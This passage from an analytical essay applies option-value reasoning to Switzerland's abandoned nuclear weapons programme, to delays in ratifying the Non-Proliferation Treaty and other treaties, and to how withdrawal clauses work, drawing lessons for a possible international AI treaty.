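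Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council, appointed an atomic energy commission in 1946. Karl Kobelt, the defence minister, told parliament that the commission was not planning nuclear weapons, which Stüssi-Lauterburg considers a rather liberal reading of its secret instructions. By 1955 the commission had obtained ten tonnes of uranium and put half into a war reserve, according to SwissCommunity's *Ban nuclear weapons yes but*. As in Sweden, any weapon would have to build on civilian industry. In a 1956 report quoted by Cerutti, Kobelt's successor, Paul Chaudet, wrote that the military use of atomic energy depended closely on civilian progress.

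### A right that voters refused to give up

In July 1958 the Federal Council declared that the army needed the most effective weapons to protect the country's independence and neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons. It asked for more studies but did not order any weapons. That October Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly.

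This was close to a rule for exercising an option, because it specified the event that would make the weapons worth having. France broke the monopoly in February 1960, but Switzerland did not start building them. A Swiss defence plan of June 1966 still stated that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force a decision.

A month after the French test, the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, asked for permission to seek offers for finished weapons from all three older nuclear powers and to propose joint trials to France and Sweden. The Federal Council refused. It told parliament in June 1960 that Switzerland could neither buy nor make the weapons for the time being, but should follow developments so that it could consider later opportunities.

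Opponents of the bomb put two initiatives to the voters. The first would have banned nuclear weapons in the constitution, which meant renouncing them with nothing in return. Voters rejected it in April 1962 by 537,138 to 286,895. The second would have required a referendum before the army could acquire such weapons, and voters rejected it in 1963 by 451,238 to 274,061. The government had argued that voters could not judge the matter without secret information, and that publishing that information might lead a supplier to withhold the weapons. Someone who only wanted to keep the decision open would also have voted no, so the two results do not show that most voters wanted a bomb.

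### Uranium or plutonium

In November 1963 an unsigned 58-page report set out how Switzerland could make nuclear weapons itself. Less than two weeks later the army's planning staff estimated the cost of two routes. Stüssi-Lauterburg's figures match the usual ones. The table adds an estimate from 1968, whose total assumes the yearly spending would have lasted the full 15 years.

| Estimate | Total (million francs) | Period | Average per year |
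|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, enriched uranium | 720 | 35 years | 21 |
| 1963, plutonium | 2,100 | 27 years | 78 |
| 1968, enriched uranium | 1,500–2,625 | 15 years | 100–175 |

Swiss defence spending probably exceeded a billion francs a year by 1963, which would put the average annual costs of the two routes studied that year below about 2% and 8% of the budget. Spending would have been heaviest early on, because a state pays for most of its plants before it has any weapons. A firmer comparison is with the 100 Mirage fighters, the aircraft meant to carry the bombs, which Switzerland ordered in 1961 for 871 million francs. A nuclear weapons programme using uranium was estimated to cost less.

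The 720 million included 20 million for pure research, but Stüssi-Lauterburg does not report how many weapons either of the 1963 totals would have bought. In May 1964 the planners set their first requirement at 50 bombs for the Mirage, each several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. SwissCommunity reports that another 200 were to follow. In a federal paper that February, Oser and Weber (1964) had asked for a study of underground tests before any further decision. The study that followed in April proposed explosions in caverns, in a region where the army could seal off the area within two or three kilometres.

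The cheaper route, which depended on enriching uranium, was also the less certain one. In 1964 the general staff was still asking for money to find out whether centrifuges would work. By 1968 the estimate for the uranium route had at least doubled, but the later plan was for 400 warheads, some of them for missiles, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from higher costs rather than a larger arsenal. These figures are therefore no better than the Swedish revisions for estimating volatility.

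### What the fighter aircraft did to the estimates

On 24 April 1964 the Federal Council asked parliament for another 576 million francs for the Mirages (Swiss Parliament, 1964). Parliament's report on the affair calls the size of the request unique in the history of the federal state. The aircraft would have cost 66% more than parliament had approved three years earlier. Parliament opened the first inquiry of its kind, concluded that it had been misled, and cut the order to 57 aircraft.

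On the same day, the chief of the general staff applied for 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium in Switzerland, study centrifuges and investigate weapon design and testing. In June the Federal Council allowed him one expert.

The 20 million would have bought information and a shorter path to a weapon, like the first stage of the AI programme in the decision tree. Suppose the weapons would have been worth 1,100 million if many European states acquired their own, and nothing otherwise. After the research, the uranium route would have cost another 700 million, for a gain of 400 million in the first case. If the research was necessary to keep the option open, it was worth buying as long as the chance of many European states acquiring weapons was above 5%. But if the remaining cost had risen by the same proportion as the cost of the Mirages, to about 1,160 million, Switzerland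 would not have built the weapons even in that case, and the research would have been worth nothing.

Ministers had good reason to doubt the army's estimates after the Mirage affair, so they may have understood the value of waiting and still refused the money. Stüssi-Lauterburg does not suggest that they weighed that value, though. He attributes the decision to a loss of trust between parliament and the government, and between the government and its own military department.

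### From signature to a committee with almost no money

Nello Celio, who became defence minister in 1967, inherited a plan for a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff over five years, but he allowed only two or three people. He also thought it would be wrong to sign the proposed treaty without getting something in exchange, which is how a state should bargain over an option it doubts it will use. He moved to the finance ministry on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, and his officials there later refused 1.5 million francs for centrifuge research in the 1970 budget.

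Switzerland's civilian reactor programme was also failing. Wildi's *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor* describes a decade of work by companies, utilities and federal agencies on a Swiss heavy-water reactor. The experimental plant at Lucens suffered a partial meltdown in January 1969, which left the country more dependent on foreign reactors and fuel.

Switzerland signed the treaty on 27 November 1969. *Diplomatische Dokumente der Schweiz* (Dodis, 2012) describes the idea of a Swiss bomb as dying in these years, though hesitantly. *Zwischen Atomwaffe und Atomsperrvertrag* (Wollenmann, 2004), a thesis on the path from the nuclear option to the treaty, also takes 1969 as its end point. But the renunciation took legal effect only with ratification.

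Meanwhile, in April 1969, the military department had created a small committee on nuclear questions to keep Switzerland close enough to building a nuclear weapon that it could reconsider if the treaty failed, particularly if Germany acquired nuclear weapons. The committee met 27 times in almost 20 years. From 1970 to 1972 it spent 67,949 francs, including the salaries of two physicists. This was about a third of one per cent of the sum the general staff had wanted in 1964 for three years of research.

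Switzerland kept very little for that price. Committee members discussed how the country might buy and store natural uranium, unaware that five and a half tonnes were already in a federal powder factory. A magazine had reported the stock in 1958, and the Federal Council placed it under international inspection in 1981. By the mid-1980s the members doubted that their work had a purpose. The committee asked the government to dissolve it, and the government did so in 1988. Adner and Levinthal's warning that projects outlive their usefulness applies here, but Switzerland lost almost nothing by keeping such a small committee going.

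### Waiting or delay

Switzerland ratified the treaty seven years and three months after signing it, a gap often rounded to eight years. The Federal Council did not ask parliament to ratify it until 30 October 1974, almost five years after signature, and parliament then took more than two years to agree.

Switzerland may have deliberately waited to see what West Germany would do. Stüssi-Lauterburg lists uncertainty about German nuclear weapons among the reasons Swiss planning moved slowly. The US State Department telegram *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969) records that West Germany signed the treaty one day after Switzerland. The West German parliament approved ratification in February 1974, eight months before the Federal Council acted. This sequence is consistent with deliberate waiting, but it could also be a coincidence, and the telegram is not evidence of what Swiss ministers intended.

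As a country with a nuclear industry, Switzerland could also reasonably want to know how inspectors would treat it before ratifying. A report to the Austrian Parliament, written after India's nuclear test of 1974, recorded 80 ratifications but only 32 safeguards agreements in force. If the government was waiting for its own agreement, it still ratified before that agreement took effect. The *Accord entre la Confédération suisse et l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1978) entered into force 18 months after ratification, though negotiators may have known its main terms earlier.

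Foreign minister Pierre Graber explained the government's reasoning to a parliamentary committee in November 1976. In the speech, published as *Exposé des Vorstehers des Politischen Departements, P. Graber* (2022), he said that the Federal Council had studied the question with great care since 1969 and re-examined it in 1974, and again after a committee of the upper house raised doubts. He was trying to persuade reluctant members, so he had an incentive to present the delay as careful study.

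Graber argued mainly that staying out of the treaty would make it harder for Switzerland to obtain nuclear supplies. Countries that exported nuclear technology had begun to coordinate their controls in what he called the London Club, and they favoured members of the treaty. Canada was refusing Switzerland its best terms until it ratified, and the United States intended to renegotiate its nuclear agreements. No other country could replace Switzerland's usual suppliers of uranium and equipment within ten years. Graber also preferred the treaty's inspections, which covered only the flow of nuclear material and would end if Switzerland left. The alternative was an unused agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that would have covered all Swiss nuclear plants and followed Swiss exports abroad.

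Much of this information did not exist in 1969. Graber dated the suppliers' new controls to the previous two years, so a government that had waited for information did receive some. It learned mainly that waiting now had greater disadvantages, whereas a state in McDonald and Siegel's model waits to learn whether the project itself is worthwhile.

The later part of the gap looks like domestic delay. Graber said the government had been unanimous since 1974. The upper house's committee obtained a further report, dated January 1976, and the house approved the treaty that June. The lower house's committee broke off its discussions in August to hold hearings, where members were still debating whether Switzerland might need its own bomb. The lower house agreed on 14 December, and Switzerland deposited its ratification in March 1977.

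Other neutral countries ratified much sooner, Finland in February 1969 and Austria in June, according to the IAEA's *Chronologie ratifications du TNP*. These two gave up less because earlier treaties already barred them from nuclear weapons. Sweden is the better comparison, and it also ratified quickly, although it had done more work on a weapon than Switzerland. Swiss ministers may therefore have waited on purpose until 1974, but neither Graber's speech nor Stüssi-Lauterburg's summary contains any mention of a plan to wait until particular states had joined or particular facts were known. Without such a plan, a government can easily describe its indecision as a strategy afterwards.

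### Sweden and Switzerland compared

| | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Last cost estimate | 1,950 million kronor for 100 weapons (1965) | 100–175 million francs a year for 400 warheads (1968) |
| Time required | 5.5 years from a decision to production | 15 years to complete the arsenal |
| Staff proposed for preparatory work | 395 | 15, rising to 52 |
| Signed the treaty | August 1968 | November 1969 |
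| Ratified | January 1970 | March 1977 |

Swedish and Swiss planners estimated cost, time and staff in enough detail for ministers to compare the routes. The Swedish total, roughly 1,600 million Swiss francs at the exchange rates of the time, fell between the two Swiss estimates of 1963. Because neither country built a weapon, nobody knows whether the estimates were accurate. The real totals would probably have been higher, since the Swedish dates kept slipping and the Swiss Mirages cost far more than planned.

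Like the Swedish studies, the Swiss ones did not estimate the value of having the weapons. Swiss officers disagreed about what the weapons were for. The Independent, citing declassified files, reports that the army was prepared to use atomic bombs on Swiss soil against an invader. The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) recounts that Etienne Primault, who commanded the air force, instead imagined an aircraft that could carry them to Moscow. A weapon that deters an attack is worth much more than one used on a country's own territory after deterrence has failed. The published accounts also describe no Swiss estimate of how likely the country was to need the weapons, or of how much it should pay to keep the choice open.

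Switzerland and Sweden each followed part of the logic of option theory. They postponed an expensive, irreversible step and expected to learn from disarmament talks and from what other states did. Switzerland came closer to stating when it would build, while Sweden paid for research that would have let it build sooner. Under the theory, a government needs both, because a right to build is worth little if its holder cannot recognise when to use it or cannot act in time. A government should also reconsider what to ask for in return for giving up that right as circumstances change. Celio wanted something in return for a Swiss signature, but by 1976 Graber was mainly presenting ratification to parliament as a way to avoid penalties.

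Switzerland and Sweden were both wealthy, neutral democracies that renounced nuclear weapons. Their cases cannot show whether governments that built the weapons, such as those of France and India, had better studies or expected greater benefits. They also cannot show that poor valuation led to renunciation, because there is no similar state with good valuations to compare them with. The two cases are not independent either, since Swiss officers considered working with Sweden, both countries relied on foreign nuclear suppliers, and both faced the same treaty. Stüssi-Lauterburg thinks the Swiss studies probably strengthened American efforts to negotiate that treaty.

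## Delaying accession to a restraint treaty

Switzerland took more than seven years to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty after signing it, and some other states took far longer to join. Delay preserves a government's rights to build and to join later, but whether it is worth anything depends on what the government expects to learn and on how much it would permanently give up by joining.

*To Wait or Not to Wait* (Spirig and Weder, 2004) treats a similar choice, whether to join the European Union, as an investment decision. When it was written, ten countries had just joined the EU, while Switzerland, which had applied in 1992, was still outside. Swiss politicians were divided between joining at once and never joining. Spirig and Weder ask when a country should wait instead.

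### Joining now or in a year

In their model, a country pays a one-off cost to join, for example to rewrite its laws, and then receives a net benefit every year. It does not yet know how large the yearly benefit will be, but it will find out in a year's time. The value of joining now is

NPV(now) = −I₀ + E(V) + E(V)/i

where I₀ is the cost of joining today, E(V) the expected yearly benefit and i the discount rate. The last term is today's value of receiving the benefit in every later year, for ever. If the country waits a year and joins only if the news is good, the value is

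NPV(wait) = p × [−I₁/(1 + i) + V_H/i]

where p is the chance of good news, V_H the yearly benefit in that case and I₁ the cost of joining next year.

Suppose joining costs 100 in either year, the discount rate is 10%, and good and bad news are equally likely. If the expected benefit is 10 a year, joining now is worth −100 + 10 + 100, or 10. The value of waiting depends on how far apart the two possible benefits are.

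| Yearly benefit will prove to be | Value of joining now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or 2 | 10 | 44.5 | Wait |
| 12 or 8 | 10 | 14.5 | Wait |
| 11 or 9 | 10 | 9.5 | Join now |

In the last row, membership would still be worth 99 after bad news, against a joining cost of 100. The state does better to join now, because waiting would give up a year's benefit of 10 in return for saving about 9 in interest on that cost and an even chance of avoiding a loss of 1.

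The case for waiting depends more on whether the state can recover the joining cost than on whether it may leave. Suppose the state joins now and learns that the benefit is only 2 a year. If it left, it would lose the 2 and recover none of the 100, so it would stay, and a right to leave would be worth nothing. If it could recover the whole 100 by leaving, joining now would be worth 45.5, slightly more than waiting. If it could recover less than 98, waiting would again be better.

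A right to leave has value if membership could become harmful. If the yearly benefit will be either 30 or −10, that right raises the value of joining now from 10 to 60. Waiting is still worth more, at 104.5, because a state that waits avoids the joining cost of 100 if the benefit turns out to be −10.

Spirig and Weder also find that a higher joining cost makes waiting more attractive, since a state that waits pays the cost later and only if the news is good. But if a state expects to learn nothing more, the ordinary NPV rule applies.

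Spirig and Weder use the model to explain why eastern European countries joined the EU before Switzerland. The eastern countries needed most of the reforms anyway, so membership added little to their costs. Switzerland would have had to change its system of direct democracy and accept higher interest rates, and its bilateral agreements with the EU already gave it some of the benefits. A proposed European constitution had also made the future of the EU less certain. Spirig and Weder call their analysis suggestive, and they do not estimate any of the inputs. Switzerland is still outside the EU more than twenty years later, which could reflect a high value of waiting or a lasting majority against membership.

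### What can change during the wait

The cost of joining a treaty that restrains a technology includes dismantling facilities and losing staff who would be hard to rehire. A state with no programme has little to dismantle, but it gives up the right to build one. Its joining cost therefore includes the value of that right, minus whatever value a right to withdraw would preserve. The yearly benefit of joining is what the state gains from its rivals' restraint and from any shared technology, minus what its own programme would have brought.

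A state that keeps building while it waits will have more to dismantle later, which raises the cost of joining. Waiting loses its advantage once that cost rises from 100 to 110 if the yearly benefit will be 12 or 8, but only once it reaches 176 if the benefit will be 18 or 2. Building can also improve the state's bargaining position, because it can demand more in return for renouncing the programme after each technical success, as in the decision tree for an AI programme.

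The offer of membership may also lapse. In the case of 12 or 8, the state should join at once if there is more than a 31% chance that the offer will be gone next year. In the case of 18 or 2, that chance would have to exceed 78%.

A state may also delay because it expects a better offer. A state that expects a benefit of 11 or 9 should join now unless it thinks members will cut its joining cost by more than 1 next year. Members that reward reluctant states therefore give other states a reason to delay, even when those states have almost nothing to learn by waiting.

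### When every state waits for the others

In the model, the news arrives regardless of what the state does. But the most important news about a restraint treaty may be whether a rival joins, and the rival may be waiting to see whether the state joins. Suppose two rivals each face a joining cost of 100. Each gains 18 a year if both are members, but a sole member gains only 2 a year.

| Situation | Value to the state |
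|---|---|
| Both join now | 98 |
| Both join next year | 89 |
| The state joins now and its rival follows next year | 82 |
| The state joins and its rival never does | −78 |
| Neither ever joins | 0 |

Both states would do best if both joined now. But if each expects the other to join next year regardless, each prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 89 and joining now is worth 82. They face the same choice a year later, so two governments that both want the treaty could postpone it indefinitely. If the alternative is no treaty, a state should join first only if it sees at least a 49% chance that its rival will follow next year.

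A treaty can protect the first state to ratify by taking effect only after a set number of other states, or certain named ones, have also ratified. The first state then does not have to give anything up until its rival is also bound. But each state whose ratification is essential can hold up the whole treaty. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997, but it did not take effect until 2005.

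Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, find a similar problem in treaties on clean technology. In their model, a new technology becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, but switching to it has a cost. The same starting point can lead to full participation or to none, depending on what countries expect others to do, when countries are patient, the switching cost is fairly low and wide adoption brings large savings. Narita and Wagner suggest that a long-term goal, such as a limit on global warming, can help by giving countries a shared expectation.

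The model is about adopting a technology, but the reasoning also applies to renouncing one if restraint is worth more when more states practise it. An AI treaty might set a date by which its members intend to bring every leading developer under its rules. The date would help only if governments believed that others would act on it.

Restraint can also benefit states that never join. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models the timing of treaties as a game in which spillovers among members speed up joining, while spillovers to outsiders delay it. If an AI treaty made a global disaster less likely, a state outside it would be safer too, and might free-ride by staying out even if it had nothing left to learn about the treaty.

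### How long governments take

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long European governments took to accept 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972. The 31 parties, which included the European Community as a bloc, took an average of 4.2 years from a treaty's adoption to become bound by it. Communist and democratic governments did not differ significantly in speed, though Korula had expected them to. The Nordic countries averaged 3.5 years, compared with 4.3 for the rest.

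Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years on average, while those on rivers and seas took 5.2. If governments were weighing the value of waiting, they would act sooner where delay did lasting damage, as it does to the ozone layer. But Korula suggests a domestic political explanation, that media coverage, campaigners and scientists may have sped up the atmospheric treaties.

Governments tended to be slower where more people were very concerned about local drinking water, and quicker where more people worried about climate change. Korula treats both results as significant, but the opinion data covered only about 15 parties. With so few, only the drinking-water result, a correlation of 0.77, passes the usual test of significance. She suggests that local pressure groups, fear of regulation and the public's limited attention may explain it.

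Korula also describes a 1971 study by Schachter and colleagues of 81 United Nations treaties. They found that delay often resulted from practical obstacles rather than a deliberate decision. Some governments lacked the staff to study or translate a treaty, and others had to pass new laws first. Much of this evidence came from interviews with officials, who may have preferred to cite administrative problems rather than admit reluctance. Still, a government that delays because it has not yet read a treaty is not really exercising an option to wait.

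Korula's averages include only the treaties that each country eventually accepted. A state that is still waiting, or that has decided never to join, drops out of the calculation, although it may be the one that values its freedom most. Duration models avoid this problem by estimating the chance that a country ratifies at a given moment if it has not already done so. Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, applies one to 52 agreements and 203 countries between 1975 and 2017. Its general form is

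h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h(t) is the rate of ratification at time t, h₀(t) the baseline rate for the treaty, and each x a feature of the country, such as its income or whether it has signed. If the coefficient b for signature were 0.7, for example, a country that had signed would be about twice as likely to ratify on any given day as one that had not.

Nazarova distinguishes leaders who sign a treaty they helped to negotiate from those who sign one negotiated by a predecessor. Elsewhere in the same thesis, she finds that a leader's electoral incentives affect both signature and ratification. This fits an explanation based on domestic politics better than one in which leaders wait for news about the treaty. But her timing model explains delay by income, democracy, elections and trade, none of which measures how uncertain a treaty's benefits were or when governments learned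 more about them. A direct test would check whether ratifications cluster after relevant news, such as a scientific report or a rival's decision to join.

### Late joiners to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear treaties provide better evidence of deliberate waiting, because the right they remove can be very valuable. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, study the 109 states eligible to join regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. States were less likely to ratify if they were involved in military conflicts or had resources useful for a nuclear programme. The right to build nuclear weapons would be worth most to these states. The result does not prove that they were waiting, since a government that had already decided to build a weapon would also refuse to ratify.

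In *Membership*, Kaplow (2022) argues that states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it appeared to be working, with more members, stronger inspections and better enforcement. This is consistent with states waiting to see whether others will keep their promises. Imitation would explain the effect of growing membership equally well. The effect of inspections and enforcement is stronger evidence of waiting, because a government that was only copying its neighbours would have little reason to care about either.

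India's test of a nuclear device in May 1974 showed Italy and Japan that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might fail to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which made delaying ratification more attractive. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, uses diplomatic records to show how Italy, Japan and South Korea came to ratify a treaty they had already signed. In Italy and Japan, the test strengthened opponents of ratification, some of whom wanted to keep a nuclear option. The head of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center reported that right-wing members of the ruling party now openly argued for one, which no politician would have done two months earlier.

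Suppliers of nuclear technology then made it harder to stay out. Canada would consider Italy's request for uranium only after Italy had ratified, and would supply reactors to South Korea only if that country ratified. The United States hinted that members would have better access to fuel and equipment. Italy tried to secure its supplies without ratifying, but its partners refused. It ratified in May 1975, and its prime minister, Aldo Moro, explained that Western suppliers had made uranium deliveries conditional on ratification. As in Switzerland, the government acted because the disadvantages of waiting had grown, even though recent news had made the treaty look weaker.

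Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976, more than six years after signing it. The delay had several causes. Endicott's study, as summarised by Korula, found that an election law and the Lockheed bribery scandal had taken up parliament's time. Japan also obtained better terms while it waited, including an inspection agreement that treated it as the equal of Euratom, the European nuclear community. O'Mahoney found that Henry Kissinger had secretly told the Japanese government that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. Japan's nuclear option was therefore valuable to the United States as well as to Japan, until Kissinger changed his advice after India's nuclear test.

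France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, but they are poor examples of delayed renunciation. The treaty recognises any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. Both had done so, so they could join at any time without dismantling any weapons. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as though it were a member.

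South Africa is a closer match to the model, because it dismantled six nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops had left Angola, so the government had reason to think it no longer needed the weapons, which fits a decision based on new information. However, white rule was also ending, and some observers suspect the government did not want to leave the weapons to its successor.

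### Rewards for joining early

To persuade a state to join at once, members must offer it at least as much as it would gain by waiting. In the earlier example, a founder benefit of 4.5 is enough if the yearly benefit will be 12 or 8, but the state needs 34.5 if it will be 18 or 2. Members of an AI treaty could provide this as money or as a larger share of a joint computing centre. A penalty for joining late would have to be larger, 76 in the 18-or-2 case, because the state would pay it a year later and only if the yearly benefit turned out to be 18.

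Founders also write the rules. Spirig and Weder estimate that a new EU member must adopt about 100,000 pages of law, all of it agreed by earlier members. The founders of an AI treaty would similarly decide how large a training run could be and who would inspect it. They would give up little for this influence, but rules that suit them too well could discourage the states they most need to attract later.

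A deadline is even cheaper. If the offer closes permanently this year, the state in the example gains 10 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins. But members may struggle to enforce the deadline, because they would be unlikely to turn away a leading AI power that asked to join a year late. A deadline can also exclude states that would have joined eventually. If the yearly benefit will be 17 or 1, the state would lose 1 on average by joining now, so it refuses. Without the deadline, it would have waited and had an even chance of joining next year.

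The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date rewards states for having built a weapon early, no matter when they join. An AI treaty that let members keep systems trained before a certain date would do the same. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow states to keep using existing AI, which could encourage a state to finish a training run before joining. Negotiators can limit this by choosing a date that has already passed, as they did with the nuclear treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 with a cut-off date of 1 January 1967.

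Members can instead put states that stay outside at a disadvantage. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement would do this by limiting their access to AI chips, much as Canada did with uranium and reactors in the 1970s. This would put the most pressure on states that depend on foreign chips and less on those that could make their own, which are also more likely to have programmes worth restraining.

Korula writes that states can also reduce delay by applying a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated this way for more than forty years. Under an AI treaty, a state could freeze its largest training runs for a year but put off dismantling anything until it knew more. If the freeze brought the full benefit of membership for that year, it would be worth 10 on average. The state would also keep the right to decide next year, worth 44.5 in the case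 of 18 or 2, so provisional membership would be worth 54.5. That is better than joining fully or staying out, as long as the state loses less than 10 from the freeze itself. The other members would get restraint sooner, but with no assurance that it would last beyond the year.

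## Withdrawal clauses and the option to resume

A state that has joined a treaty usually keeps a right to leave. The withdrawal clause sets out when it may leave and how much notice it must give. For a state that has renounced a programme, this right is the remaining option to build. The option's value depends on how quickly the state could rebuild the programme and how other states would react in the meantime.

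### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote the treaty's exit terms from the first paragraph of Article X. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. The drafters took the basic wording from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and added the requirements to notify the Security Council and describe the events.

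The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state, so no court or vote has to approve its reasons. The notice period mainly helps other states, by giving the Security Council time to bargain or threaten and neighbours time to prepare. Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but not its responsibility for violations it committed as a member.

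Other arms treaties use similar wording with different notice periods and conditions.

| Treaty | Notice | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | 6 months | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
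| Landmine convention (1997) | 6 months | Reasons; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict |

The last two treaties suspend the right to leave during a war, which is when a state is most likely to want the weapon.

Some treaties have no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may then leave only if all the parties consent, if they meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) gives the default notice period in the last two cases as twelve months. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, though lawyers disagree about when this plea succeeds. Finke suggests that it might succeed for an AI treaty if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic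 chance of overtaking the members.

### What the right to resume is worth

Suppose a state has renounced a programme that it would want only in an emergency, such as a sudden breakthrough by a hostile power. The chance of the emergency is 0.2, and a programme that was ready when the emergency began would be worth 100 after the ordinary costs of building it. The full option is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 = 20.

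Under a clause like Article X, the state must wait three months and then, in this example, spend three years rebuilding. If the programme loses 30% of its value for each year it arrives late, the right to leave and resume is worth

0.2 × 100 × 0.7^3.25 = 6.3

The state has kept 6.3 of the original 20 and given up 13.7. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Years from notice to a working programme | Value kept |
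|---|---|---|
| Three months' notice, three years' rebuilding | 3.25 | 6.3 |
| Twelve months' notice instead of three | 4 | 4.8 |
| Facilities left standing, so rebuilding takes one year | 1.25 | 12.8 |
| Staff dispersed, so rebuilding takes five years | 5.25 | 3.1 |
| Dismantling adds 20 to the cost of rebuilding | 3.25 | 2.3 |

Nine more months of notice cost the state 1.5, while leaving the facilities standing would have saved it 6.5. A ministry that compared treaties only by their notice periods would therefore miss most of the difference between them. Losing staff may also lower the chance of success. If a new team had only an even chance of making the programme work, the 3.1 would fall by at least half.

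Sanctions reduce the value of the right to withdraw in the same way as higher building costs. In the emergency, a programme that arrives 3.25 years late is worth 31.4. If sanctions and extra building costs together exceed 31.4, the state will never choose to withdraw, and its legal right to do so is worth nothing.

The result also depends on how quickly the emergency develops. If the programme lost only 10% of its value per year of delay, the state would keep 14.2 of the 20, but if it lost 60%, the state would keep only 1.0. A withdrawal clause is therefore far more useful against a slow military build-up than against a rival whose AI systems are improving every month. Early warning also helps, because a state that saw the emergency coming a year ahead and gave notice at once would keep 9.0, though it would risk leaving a useful treaty over a false alarm.

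The 13.7 overstates the loss for a state that would not have had a programme ready anyway. If a state would need three years to build one outside the treaty, its option is worth only 6.9, and it loses just 0.6 by joining, because of the three months' notice. If it already had laboratories and could finish in two years, its option is worth 9.8 and it loses 3.5 by joining. The clause therefore preserves much less of the option's value for a state with an advanced programme than for a state with none, which keeps almost all of it.

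### Exit as insurance

Helfer's later chapter *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes a withdrawal clause as an insurance policy. A government that is unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to join if it can leave easily, and may accept stricter obligations. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that the clause also protects a member if others leave, since it can then leave too. A long notice period makes it harder for members to leave suddenly for short-term gain.

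The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, working with Allison Nau, examined a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60% had an exit clause, according to Helfer. More than half of the security agreements had none. Treaties tend to have longer notice periods when members are strongly tempted to cheat, and they more often bar exit for the first few years when governments want to bind themselves or their successors. These patterns suggest that negotiators design exit terms for a purpose, although most of the sampled treaties are between two states and may be a poor guide to a global one.

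The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for the first three years and required at least twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023). President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it did not leave until November 2020, and the next president rejoined in February 2021. A government worried about its successors can make its promise firmer with such an initial bar, though this also makes the right to resume worth less. If the emergency in the example came just after the treaty took effect, the state would have to wait three years, give a year's notice and spend three years rebuilding, which would reduce its 20 to 1.6.

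A treaty can also let members break a rule temporarily without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model such escape clauses in trade agreements, where a government may face sudden pressure at home to protect an industry. They find that greater uncertainty about that pressure makes an escape clause more useful, and that the clause makes an agreement easier to reach. But using it has to cost something. Suppose obeying a rule costs a member 5 in an ordinary year and 40 in a crisis:

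- With a penalty of 3, the member breaks the rule every year.
- With a penalty of 10, it does so only in a crisis.
- With a penalty of 50, it never uses the clause, and in a crisis it may abandon the treaty instead.

An AI treaty could include an escape clause that let a member exceed the limit on training runs if it compensated the others. But unlike a tariff, which a government can lower again after a crisis, a trained model remains usable. The member would have to delete it or place it under joint control, and others would have to trust that no copies remained. Trade practice has also differed from the theory. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) used its main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but Helfer reports that compensation and retaliation eventually played only a trivial part.

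### What easy exit costs the other members

The case against generous exit terms, which Helfer also sets out, is that they weaken the promise. A state that can leave easily may do so whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and its partners, expecting this, will invest less in the treaty. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, when deeper cooperation affects the chance that a country leaves, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, and full cooperation is never the best choice.

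The option to resume lowers the price for a state that wants payment for renouncing. Suppose renunciation costs the state 4 in ordinary times, plus the programme's expected value of 20 in the emergency. A neighbour gains 10 from the state's restraint in ordinary times, plus an expected gain of either 12 or 30 in the emergency. If the state can leave and resume after 3.25 years, the emergency portions of its loss and the neighbour's gain both fall by 31%.

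| | Permanent renunciation | Renunciation with a right to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Least the state should accept | 24 | 17.7 |
| Most the neighbour should pay, if restraint in the emergency is worth 12 | 22 | 18.2 |
| Most the neighbour should pay, if restraint in the emergency is worth 30 | 40 | 30.6 |

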